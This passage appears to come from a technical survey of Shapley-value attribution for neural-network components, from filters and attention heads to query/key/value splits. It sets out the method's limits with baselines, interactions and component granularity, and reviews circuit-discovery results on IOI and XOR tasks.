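Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which responds to one pattern across the image. Their baseline for each filter was its average output, and v was the model's accuracy. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

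They compared Shapley values with conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to neurons that takes about as much computation. Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while ranking filters by conductance required removing about twice as many. Shapley values were also more effective than removing filters one at a time for finding the filters needed to recognise four kinds of object, including zebras and carousels.

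Negative values were useful too. A smaller model that classified faces as male or female was right for only 54.7 percent of black women. Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a balanced set of faces, which raised the figure to 81.9 percent. These experiments support the ranking of filters, or the sign of their values, but they do not test the percentages assigned to them.

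### Heads, experts and layers in language models

Held and Yang looked for harmful attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They trained it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in 15 languages. For each language they calculated the heads' Shapley values from accuracy on 512 examples, with a baseline of zero, and removed the four to nine heads whose values were very probably negative. Accuracy improved by an average of 1.59 percentage points, while removing random heads usually reduced it. One head was harmful in every language except Swahili.

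The calculation took several days on one GPU and used about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based ranking. That ranking mostly maintained accuracy instead of improving it. It uses only the size of each gradient, so it can't distinguish a head that helps from one that harms.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to a much larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through two of them. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which took almost nine days on one GPU. They calculated each expert's share for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They then tested the arithmetic ranking on school maths problems, where the model normally scored about 65 percent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered its accuracy by 14 percent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the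 top 40 left it unable to solve any problems.

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat whole layers as players to decide which ones a model can do without. They use perplexity, a measure of prediction error, where lower is better. In one test, removing layer 27 on its own did the least damage, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. But removing layers 10 and 11 together gave a perplexity of 15.43, slightly better than the 15.45 from removing layers 27 and 10.

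To estimate the layers' Shapley values in a 32-layer model, researchers measured 8,000 random subsets of between 18 and 30 layers. They trained a small network to predict these results and used its predictions for 80,000 more subsets. On new subsets of the same sizes, the predictions explained about 94 percent of the variance. In a test that included subsets of 12, 14 and 16 layers, they explained only 25 percent. The scores therefore reflect what a layer does when most of the others are running, whereas the Shapley formula gives small subsets as much weight as large ones.

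That may be an advantage for pruning. After Ding and colleagues removed 12 layers from LLaMA-2-7B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 38.1, compared with 58.1 for the best of four other layer-pruning methods. The results were much worse when they drew subsets of any size. Someone who plans to remove a few layers has little need to know a layer's effect in a model that has already lost most of the others.

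*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) saves computation by using a sliding window to consider only nearby layers. Zhang and colleagues found that widely spaced layers were almost additive, which gives this approach some support, though the finding comes from one unusual model.

Other researchers use SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses average SHAP values to choose which heads to set to zero in tasks such as generating closing brackets. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) applies SHAP to a different game, dividing the output of a separate classifier that uses measurements of the heads to make predictions about the model. A head can receive a large share in this game because it is a good indicator, even if ablating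 it would not change the model's answer.

### Query, key and value

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use the Shapley value inside a single attention head, to divide its importance among its query, key and value. With only three players they need no sampling. For each head they test all eight combinations, taking some of the three from the normal prompt and the rest from a baseline prompt. The query's share is:

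⅓ [v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙ [v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓ [v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The weights come from the six possible orders. The query comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the key in one, and second after the value in one.

The Shapley value is an alternative to UNPACK, the method from Chen and colleagues that always divides a head's credit equally among its query, key and value. Suppose we ignore softmax and treat a head's output as query × key × value. If all three are 0 on the baseline prompt, the output is 0 unless all three take their values from the normal prompt, so the Shapley value also gives each a third. But suppose all three are 1 on the baseline prompt, and on the normal prompt the query is 2, the key is still 1 and the value is 3. The output rises from 1 to 6. Changing the query alone adds 1, changing the value alone adds 2, and their interaction adds another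 2. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them, giving 2 to the query, 3 to the value and nothing to the key, which did not change.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, Saurez and colleagues found that the query had the largest share in name mover heads and the key in S-inhibition heads. The result for the name movers fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-inhibition heads work largely by changing the name movers' queries.

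Saurez and colleagues, however, use a v that measures how far a head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. This leaves out whatever later components do in response, so the shares don't divide the behaviour of the model itself. They combine these shares with other scores to find whole circuits. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the circuits had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for two gradient-based methods. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no gradients, but it tests all the steps together, so it doesn't show how much the Shapley shares improved the circuits.

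## What the Shapley value cannot recover

In the first invented model, where A and B are redundant, the Shapley value gives them 62.5 and 37.5 percent. It gives them the same percentages in a second model, where they are synergistic:

| | Redundant model | Synergistic model |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) | 3 | 2 |
| v(B) | 2 | 1 |
| v(AB) | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| A's Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 |
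| B's Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the redundant model, A adds more if we switch it on first, and in the synergistic model, it adds more if we switch it on second. The average is 2.5 in both models, so we can't use it to tell whether A adds more with B or without B.

Anyone who used the shares as a forecast would expect removing A to cost 2.5 and leave 1.5. In fact it leaves 2 in the redundant model and 1 in the synergistic one. With two components, the forecast is always wrong by half the interaction:

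loss from removing A = A's Shapley value + ½ × interaction

The same shares can occur with an interaction of any size. If v(A) were 0 and v(B) were −1, with v(AB) still 4, the interaction would be 5 and the shares would not change, but removing A would make the model favour the wrong answer. The Shapley value loses more information as the number of components grows. Ten components have 1,024 possible selections, and the Shapley value reduces the measurements for all of them to ten numbers.

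### Guessing behaviour from shares

Even a share of zero doesn't mean that a component is dispensable. Suppose v(none) = 0, v(A) = −1, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 2, where v is the logit difference. A lowers the logit difference by 1 when it runs alone and raises it by 1 when B is running, so its Shapley value is 0 and B gets 100 percent. But removing A while B is running halves the logit difference from 2 to 1.

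*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a medical paper that concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods that divide a model's output among its input features and are both complete (their term for efficient) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

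A feature's share provably does not determine how the output responds to small changes in that feature. For any share and any pattern of response, a sufficiently flexible family of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, contains a model that has both. This is possible because the share is calculated by comparing the input with a baseline some distance away. Bending the function between the two can give the feature any share without altering the output near the input. Someone who knows only the share therefore has no guarantee of predicting better than chance whether raising the feature would raise the output.

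The proof relies on worst cases, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested a very simple family of random functions, where the sign of the share pointed the wrong way between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting which direction of change would raise the output, and at finding features the output was insensitive to. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data. On images every method was close to chance, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the failures there.

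The theorem concerns small changes to continuous inputs, whereas an ablation switches a component off. For ablations, the two-component tables already show that equal shares can go with different effects. Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model, which also works well for ablations. To learn what removing A does, we can run the model without A, which takes one extra run per prompt, far fewer than estimating a Shapley value.

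Shares are no better as a guide to amplifying a component. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. That person might try to raise x, but 2 is the maximum score, so any change in x lowers the score. A researcher who doubles a component's output because the component has a large positive share could make the same mistake.

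### Other baselines, other shares

Every Shapley value depends on the baseline of the value function it divides. In the earlier example, where an attention weight rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and a value from 1 to 4, the two changes had equal effects when made separately, so the Shapley value assigns half of the increase in the head's output to each.

If the baseline value is 3.5 instead of 1, the output rises by 2.5 from the baseline. Changing only the weight now adds 2.1, changing only the value adds 0.1, and the interaction adds 0.3. The Shapley value assigns 90 percent of the rise to the weight and 10 percent to the value, although the head's computation on the prompt we want to explain is unchanged.

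Kumar and colleagues suggest reading such shares as answers to the contrastive question of why the network produced this output rather than the baseline's. On that reading, the two sets of shares don't conflict. But people find a contrast useful when it involves something they might have expected, and an average output may be one that no actual input produces.

When the baseline is zero, the Shapley value always splits a product equally among its factors. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share, however large or small its own value is. They argue that nobody would find it informative to split a linear model's output equally among all the features that have any effect, and that the Shapley value is no better for multiplicative models.

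Additivity across games rules out the alternative. The game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call that axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. The objection is weaker for components than for input features. Researchers already add the logit differences from two prompts, so it is reasonable to want the shares to add up too. But the axiom doesn't make an equal split of a product any more informative.

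### States the model never meets

Calculating a Shapley value requires running the model in many states that it never enters in normal operation. For a head in GPT-2 small, half of the Shapley weight falls on subsets in which fewer than 72 of the other 143 heads are running. The heads still running then receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

Kumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with input features. Suppose a model has three inputs and the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third with a random value creates an input that breaks this rule, and the model's response to it may have little to do with anything it learned. They cite Slack and others, who showed that people can exploit this. A model can discriminate illegally on real cases but not on the artificial ones that a SHAP algorithm generates, so the explanation makes it look fair.

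One could instead draw the missing features from values that are plausible given the others. This avoids the artificial cases, but a feature the model ignores can then get credit because it helps to predict one the model uses. For components, this would mean replacing an ablated head's output with one that fits the outputs of the heads still running. A head that merely duplicated information might then get a large share of the credit even if nothing used its output. Kumar and colleagues consider both options seriously flawed.

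Other critics object to some of the selections themselves. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant ones a value other than zero. Consider an output that is 0 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and is 1 otherwise. If both inputs are 1, then x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₂ is irrelevant in this sense. With fair coin flips as the baseline, these are the average outputs:

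| Inputs held at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Fixing x₂ first lowers the average by 0.25, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −0.125. This value comes entirely from cases in which x₁ has been replaced. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this to the averaging. Every coalition is acceptable in a cooperative game, but the paper argues that some sets of features should not count in an explanation.

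Whether −0.125 is a mistake depends on what we want the share to measure. x₂ had no part in determining the output on this input, but it does affect what happens when x₁ changes, just as the backup heads matter when the name movers are missing. The Shapley value combines these two kinds of influence in a single number.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) defends the use of artificial states. It defines its quantity as the loss that results from an intervention, so the model's behaviour in those states is part of what is being measured, not a source of error. This definition makes clear what the number means, but it doesn't help a researcher who wanted to learn how the model normally operates.

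### Which end of a chain gets the credit

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an induction head depends on a previous token head. If the answer needs both heads and no other component under study, the Shapley value gives each head half the credit. The symmetry axiom requires this equal split even though one head works through the other.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops this axiom. The researcher gives more weight to orders that match what is known about causes, or uses only those. The shares still add up to the full effect. The method is meant for input features that influence each other in the world. If one feature completely determines another, the cause gets all the credit they share in any order that puts it first, because the second feature then adds no information.

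The same rule has the opposite effect on a chain of components. If we switch on the previous token head first, the output doesn't change, because the induction head is still ablated. The induction head then gets all the credit when we switch it on. In the data, knowing a cause tells us something about its effects, but an ablated component can't respond to anything upstream. To credit the earlier head, we would have to switch on the later one first.

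If we use only the order that switches on the name movers before the backups, the name movers get 77 percent instead of 49. This fits the view that the backups are a reserve, but we had to decide which group was the reserve before calculating anything.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another reply, which can keep all the orders and divides each share into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change from the feature itself, and the indirect part is the change from other features responding to it. We can adapt this to the two heads by switching one on while the other is frozen, then letting the other respond. The previous token head's half is entirely indirect, and the induction head's half is entirely direct. This is more informative than two equal shares, and it doesn't favour either end of the chain.

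Both methods need information that the model's inputs and outputs don't supply. *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements them, requires the user to specify at least a partial causal order and, for the causal version, where there are hidden common causes. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the shares depend so much on the user's knowledge. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they know the order of the layers exactly, but that order doesn't determine whether early or late causes should get more credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* allows either.

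### Cutting a component in two

Shares also depend on how researchers divide the network into components. Suppose A and B are both necessary for a behaviour worth 1, so each gets ½. If we treat A as two parts, both necessary, each of the three components gets ⅓. A's total rises from ½ to ⅔, although the network is the same.

The effect depends on how the parts work together:

| How A's two parts work | A's total | B's share |
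|---|---|---|
| Undivided | ½ | ½ |
| Both parts are necessary | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Either part is enough | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Each part supplies half of A's effect | ½ | ½ |

When either part of A is enough, B completes the set in the two thirds of orders where it doesn't come first. A's total stays at ½ in the last row because each part has its own interaction with B, worth ½, and splits that value equally with B.

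The distortion grows with the number of parts. If an attention layer and an MLP layer are both necessary, each gets half the credit. If all twelve of the attention layer's heads are necessary and we count them separately, the heads together get 12/13, or 92 percent. A finding that attention matters more than the MLPs could therefore result from counting attention by head and MLPs by layer.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about a feature C that duplicates B. If we count both B and C, A's share becomes ⅓ of its effect alone plus ⅔ of its effect with B, instead of half of each. This lowers A's share from 62.5 to 58 percent in the redundant model and raises it to 67 percent in the synergistic model. They note that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree because only one included a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

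*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. Overlapping circuit components may pose a similar problem for anyone who wants one ranking to hold across retrained copies of a network.

Researchers can keep a finer division from changing the larger shares by dividing in stages. Saurez and colleagues divide each head's importance among its query, key and value, and the head's total would be the same if they divided it into ten parts. They still have to choose the units at the outer level, where they use heads rather than layers or neurons.

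### Reporting interactions as well

One way to distinguish the two models with identical shares is to report the interaction alongside the shares. Two components have only one interaction, but with three or more, the interaction between A and B may depend on which other components are active, so researchers need a rule for summarising it. The four Shapley axioms, extended to interactions, no longer single out one rule, so researchers have added various further conditions.

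The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two components over random orders in which the pair moves as a single unit. Its defining condition is that the index for A and B equals A's Shapley value when B always runs minus A's Shapley value when B never runs. In the redundant model this is 2 − 3 = −1. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because A and B keep their full Shapley values of 2.5 and 1.5, which already add up to 4, and the interaction of −1 is added to them.

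Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that without efficiency the earlier index can exaggerate interactions or give them a sign that looks wrong. Their own index restores efficiency. When limited to pairs, it gives each component its effect when running alone, and each pair its interaction in the presence of the components that precede both, averaged over all orders. The scores for the redundant model then sum to 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and those for the synergistic model to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

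Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this rule pushes every larger interaction into the pairs and leaves too little for the single components. The Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v(S) under a certain weighting of the selections. Faith-Shap adds a term for every pair to this approximation and again finds the best fit, requiring it to match v(S) exactly when S contains no components or all of them.

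The three rules disagree even about a very simple case. Suppose a behaviour worth 1 needs all three of its components:

| Index, up to pairs | Each component | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

The first two rules give pairs different values because the third component precedes the pair in half of all orders when the pair is treated as a single unit, but precedes both members in only a third of orders when they are treated separately. The −⅙ in the last row comes from approximating a three-way effect with pairs, and doesn't mean that any component does harm. The resulting formula is wrong by ⅙ for every selection of one or two components.

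If we also score triples, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give 0 to every component and pair and 1 to the triple, which describes the behaviour exactly. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which presents a single method for estimating all three indices, notes that scores of this kind depend on the largest group size the researcher allows, so we need to know that size to interpret a pair score.

### An odd number of ones

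Aghilar and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a single signed number can't represent several kinds of cooperation. Their example is a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline replaces an input with a fair coin flip.

If any input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So v(S) is ½ for every selection except the full one, where it equals the actual output. No input has an effect alone, and no pair interacts unless the third input is present. The entire effect is a three-way interaction of +½ if the output is 1 and −½ if it is 0.

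Their theorem correctly states that the Shapley interaction index gives each pair +¼ or −¼, which turns a three-way effect into three apparent pairwise ones. It also states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, which misses the cooperation. The zeros are right only if the researcher allows groups of three, and then both indices also score the triple correctly. When we stop at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±⅙ and Faith-Shap gives it ±¼, because the XOR is the behaviour in the last table multiplied by ±½.

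The theorem is therefore a good argument against stopping at pairs, and a weaker one against signed scores in general. Aghilar and colleagues say that it is not a universal impossibility result. The example does show that it is risky to read a positive sign as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The XOR works the same way on every input, but its scores are positive when the output is 1 and negative when it is 0. Measuring the prediction's accuracy instead of its value would remove this problem.

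### Unique, redundant and synergistic

In place of one score, Aghilar and colleagues give each component three. They measure its gain, which is how much it improves the result when we add it to a selection of the others, for every possible selection. Then:

unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain when added to nothing − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when added to nothing

In the XOR, each input scores 0, 0 and ½ when the gain is the reduction in squared error. The profile also separates the two models that the Shapley value can't tell apart:

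| A's profile | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Synergistic model | 2 | 0 | 1 |

These scores describe a range and are not shares of a total. With many components, the smallest and largest gains each come from a single selection, which may be unusual, and the profile doesn't show the gains in between.

### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues calculated this profile for ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 selections, using average activations as the baseline, and repeated this on five samples of prompts. It took about 21 minutes on one CPU. These are the results for two of the name movers, in units of logit difference:

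| | Layer 9, head 6 | Layer 10, head 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain (unique) | −1.214 | −0.245 |
| Gain when added to nothing | 0.153 | −0.235 |
| Largest gain | 0.191 | 0.783 |
| Redundant | 1.368 | 0.010 |
| Synergistic | 0.038 | 1.018 |

The two heads belong to the same class but have nearly opposite profiles. Head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) slightly hurts performance by itself but helps considerably when combined with certain other heads. That makes sense for a name mover, which relies on the S-inhibition heads.

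Head 9.6 never raises the logit difference much, and in one selection lowers it by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with backup behaviour, but Wang and colleagues classed the head as an ordinary name mover. A backup's gain should be near zero when it isn't needed, not strongly negative. The head's redundancy score of 1.368 is also far larger than the 0.153 it can supply alone, so most of that score must come from selections where the head lowers the logit difference, not from contributions that other heads could replace.

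In the paper's appendix, a selection contains the heads that keep running, and the researchers ablate the rest. "Added to nothing" in the middle row therefore means restoring one head while the other nine are ablated. The paper calls this the activation-patching score and concludes that heads such as 10.0 are nearly invisible to patching. But researchers more often ablate one head in an otherwise intact model. This may still reveal such heads, but the paper doesn't report the effect separately.

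The paper also scores pairs of heads, by the largest positive and largest negative interaction they show in any selection. Averaged over the pairs of each kind, the scores are:

| Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |

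The top two rows agree with Wang and colleagues' account, in which S-inhibition heads depend on induction heads, and duplicate token heads supply the same signal as induction heads. However, the second row is based on a single pair.

The paper's text says that redundancy dominates pairs of name movers, as predicted, but its figures show more synergy than redundancy. The text describes the S-inhibition pairs as dominated by redundancy in one place and as mildly synergistic in another. In a larger run with 26 heads, the name movers do show more redundancy than synergy, but the difference is small (0.236 against 0.203), and that run counts four heads as name movers.

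The larger run also changed the profiles of individual heads. Head 9.6's synergy score rose from 0.038 to 0.644, and its gain when added to nothing fell from 0.153 to −0.299. With 26 heads there are too many selections to measure them all, and a sample can miss the most extreme gains. Even with perfect measurements, the scores would depend on which heads the researchers chose to study.

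## Which percentage answers which question

In the redundant model with values of 0, 3, 2 and 4, component A scores 75 percent when it runs alone, 50 percent by removal, and 62.5 percent by the Shapley value. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a researcher has to decide which question to answer before choosing one.

We test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour by running it with the other components under study ablated. We have to ablate the circuit together with its backups to find out whether removing it would end the behaviour. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating the name movers removed 11 percent of the logit difference, and ablating the documented backups as well removed 51 percent. About half the logit difference remained, so anyone who wanted to eliminate the behaviour would have to find the other components that contribute to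 it.

The Shapley value suits people who need shares that add up and who have agreed on how to divide the total. Explaining a model's answer to one prompt requires a contrast. For example, we can ask why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John" when the prompt repeated a name, and compare that prompt with one that had three different names. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats explaining the answer to a single prompt as a different task from finding a circuit for a whole capability.

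| Question | What to measure | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Is the circuit enough? | Behaviour that remains with the rest ablated | The baseline removes the relevant information without otherwise disrupting the circuit |
| Would removing it end the behaviour? | Loss from ablating the circuit and its backups together | We have found the backups |
| How should we divide the credit? | Shapley values | People accept the axioms, the baseline and the list of components |
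| What made the difference on this prompt? | Change when a component takes its value from a named alternative | The alternative is the one the question is about |

### Compared with what?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows why the alternative needs to be named. Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero lowered the logit difference, which Yavuz calls the margin, by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it.

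But the margin also barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from other capital questions. The neurons' activations were almost the same for every question. So the model relies on these neurons, but they don't explain why it chose Paris rather than Stockholm.

A second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, which asked only who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) above the final one on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

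Values from a different two-step question also lowered the margin by a median of 85 to 92 percent, depending on the model. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", whether or not the new values are related to Simba.

### Dividing responsibility for a cancer

Dividing credit for an outcome that has already occurred is a familiar problem in medicine and law. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, take the example of a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. A Norwegian study supplies the rates of lung cancer:

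| Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% |
| Smoking only | 0.95% |
| Asbestos only | 0.67% |
| Both | 4.51% |

If these rates reflect causal effects, removing smoking from people with both exposures would prevent 85 percent of their cancers, and removing asbestos would prevent 79 percent. These figures add up to 164 percent, so we can't use them as shares.

Luo and colleagues instead classify people by what would happen to them under each combination of exposures, and assign responsibility separately for each type:

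| The person gets cancer | Probability for this worker | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 67–79% | 50% | 50% |
| Whenever they smoke | 6–18% | 100% | 0% |
| Whenever they are exposed to asbestos | 0–12% | 0% | 100% |
| With either exposure | 0–12% | 50% | 50% |
| In any case | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

The probabilities depend on three assumptions. The first is that neither exposure affects the other. The second is that there is no confounding, meaning that people with different exposures don't otherwise differ in their risk once we allow for measured factors such as age. The third is monotonicity, meaning that neither exposure ever prevents cancer in anyone. The rates are consistent with monotonicity but don't establish it, because average risk can rise with exposure even if asbestos or smoking protected some people.

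Even with these assumptions, the rates give only a range for most types. The average shares are still exact. Suppose we reclassify two patients, one whose cancer depends only on smoking and one whose cancer depends only on asbestos, as one who needs both exposures and one for whom either is enough. All four rates stay the same. Smoking's total responsibility for the two patients also stays the same, because 100 + 0 equals 50 + 50. The unknown mix of types therefore cancels out:

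smoking's share = (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) ÷ (2 × 4.51) = 51.8%

Asbestos gets 45.6 percent by the same method, and the remaining 2.7 percent goes to the worker's background risk. These are the Shapley values for the four rates, divided by 4.51.

The result depends on the shares in the table, which the data don't determine. Luo and colleagues also try a rule that assigns more responsibility to the patient's vulnerability, which gives smoking 33 percent, asbestos 30 percent and background 37 percent. A rule that puts more blame on workplace exposure gives asbestos 56 to 57 percent and smoking 40 to 41 percent. These figures are ranges because the unknown mix of types no longer cancels out. A fourth rule, which puts more blame on smoking, gives it 61 to 62 percent.

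Sometimes the ranking is the same under every rule. When Luo and colleagues changed the rate for asbestos alone to an invented 4.00 percent, asbestos got a larger share than smoking under all four rules.

With a neural network, we can run the same prompt with each of two components on or off and observe all four outcomes. We don't have to infer the type from rates in a population, so confounding isn't a problem, and we can check whether monotonicity holds. Monotonicity will sometimes fail, because some components, such as negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. We still have to choose a rule for dividing the credit.

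### Two circuits above 70 percent

A percentage also doesn't settle whether a model really has a capability, such as reasoning in two steps. If we count a capability as real once a mechanism explains at least 70 percent of the behaviour, two circuits with no components in common can both pass. For example, if v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3.2, v(B) = 3 and v(AB) = 4, then A scores 80 percent and B scores 75. When A and B are the only parts under study, both can reach 70 percent only if their redundancy is at least 40 percent of the total effect.

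Two circuits can each have an accuracy of 100 percent without being redundant. If two additive circuits each supply half of a logit difference of 4, either one alone still gives the right name a logit 2 higher than the wrong one.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a real pair of this kind for the IOI task. They searched GPT-2 for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of roughly 32,500. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit always preferred the right name. The two circuits shared 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance.

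Those 96 shared edges may matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues ran everything except the first circuit, accuracy was only 46 percent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still running. The second circuit must therefore depend on the shared edges, or work only when some of the edges outside it are off.

Chen and colleagues also compared 20 circuits and found 11 edges common to all of them. Those 11 edges alone had an accuracy of over 90 percent, and three of them together reached 86.7 percent. The three form a path from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

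This small circuit probably relies on a shortcut. Because no edge feeds the head's queries or keys, the head should attend to every token about equally. It is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, so it would lower the score of "John", which appears twice, more than the score of "Mary", which appears once. That difference is enough to favor "Mary" without the steps Wang and colleagues described, and the circuit would easily pass a threshold of 70 percent.

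Yavuz found that patching all 12 neurons changed the model's preference on 28 questions. On 17 of them, patching either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons was enough to change it, and each group removed more than 100 percent of the margin.

### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Raising the threshold to 100 percent doesn't make the explanation unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning only one explanation meets the field's own standards. They trained very small networks on logic gates so they could test the possible explanations exhaustively.

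Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed two-input XOR. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fit its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

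As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Many of the circuits overlap, and many interpretations differ in how they label a single neuron, so these counts don't mean that the network contains thousands of separate mechanisms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which gives a circuit few chances to fail. Still, the experiment shows that perfect accuracy does not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in the last layers of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where 3,209 circuits passed.

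### Many circuits, one mechanism?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a partial answer: different circuits can be samples of the same mechanism. It studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence, using sets of tokens that ranged from rare to common. The 75 circuits it found had different edges, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by circuits from most of the token sets recovered at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance.

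The paper also tested whether its method could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from memory, depending on a cue. Copying and recall relied on different components, and the method distinguished them.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much less agreement on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit, such as the ablation method and the metric, using only options from published software. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement about where the model performs the task, like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

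Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73 percent of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges. The circuits' behavior agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not one mechanism described in different words.

Some of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common described a small one mainly in the late layers. These statements may be compatible, although Mahale calls them contradictory. The IOI mechanism that Wang and colleagues described runs from early layers to late ones, so a small circuit might contain only its last steps. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers differed 27 percent of the time, compared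 with 38 percent for random circuits, so the search does find something. But a reader of one such statement should expect another competent analyst to disagree fairly often.

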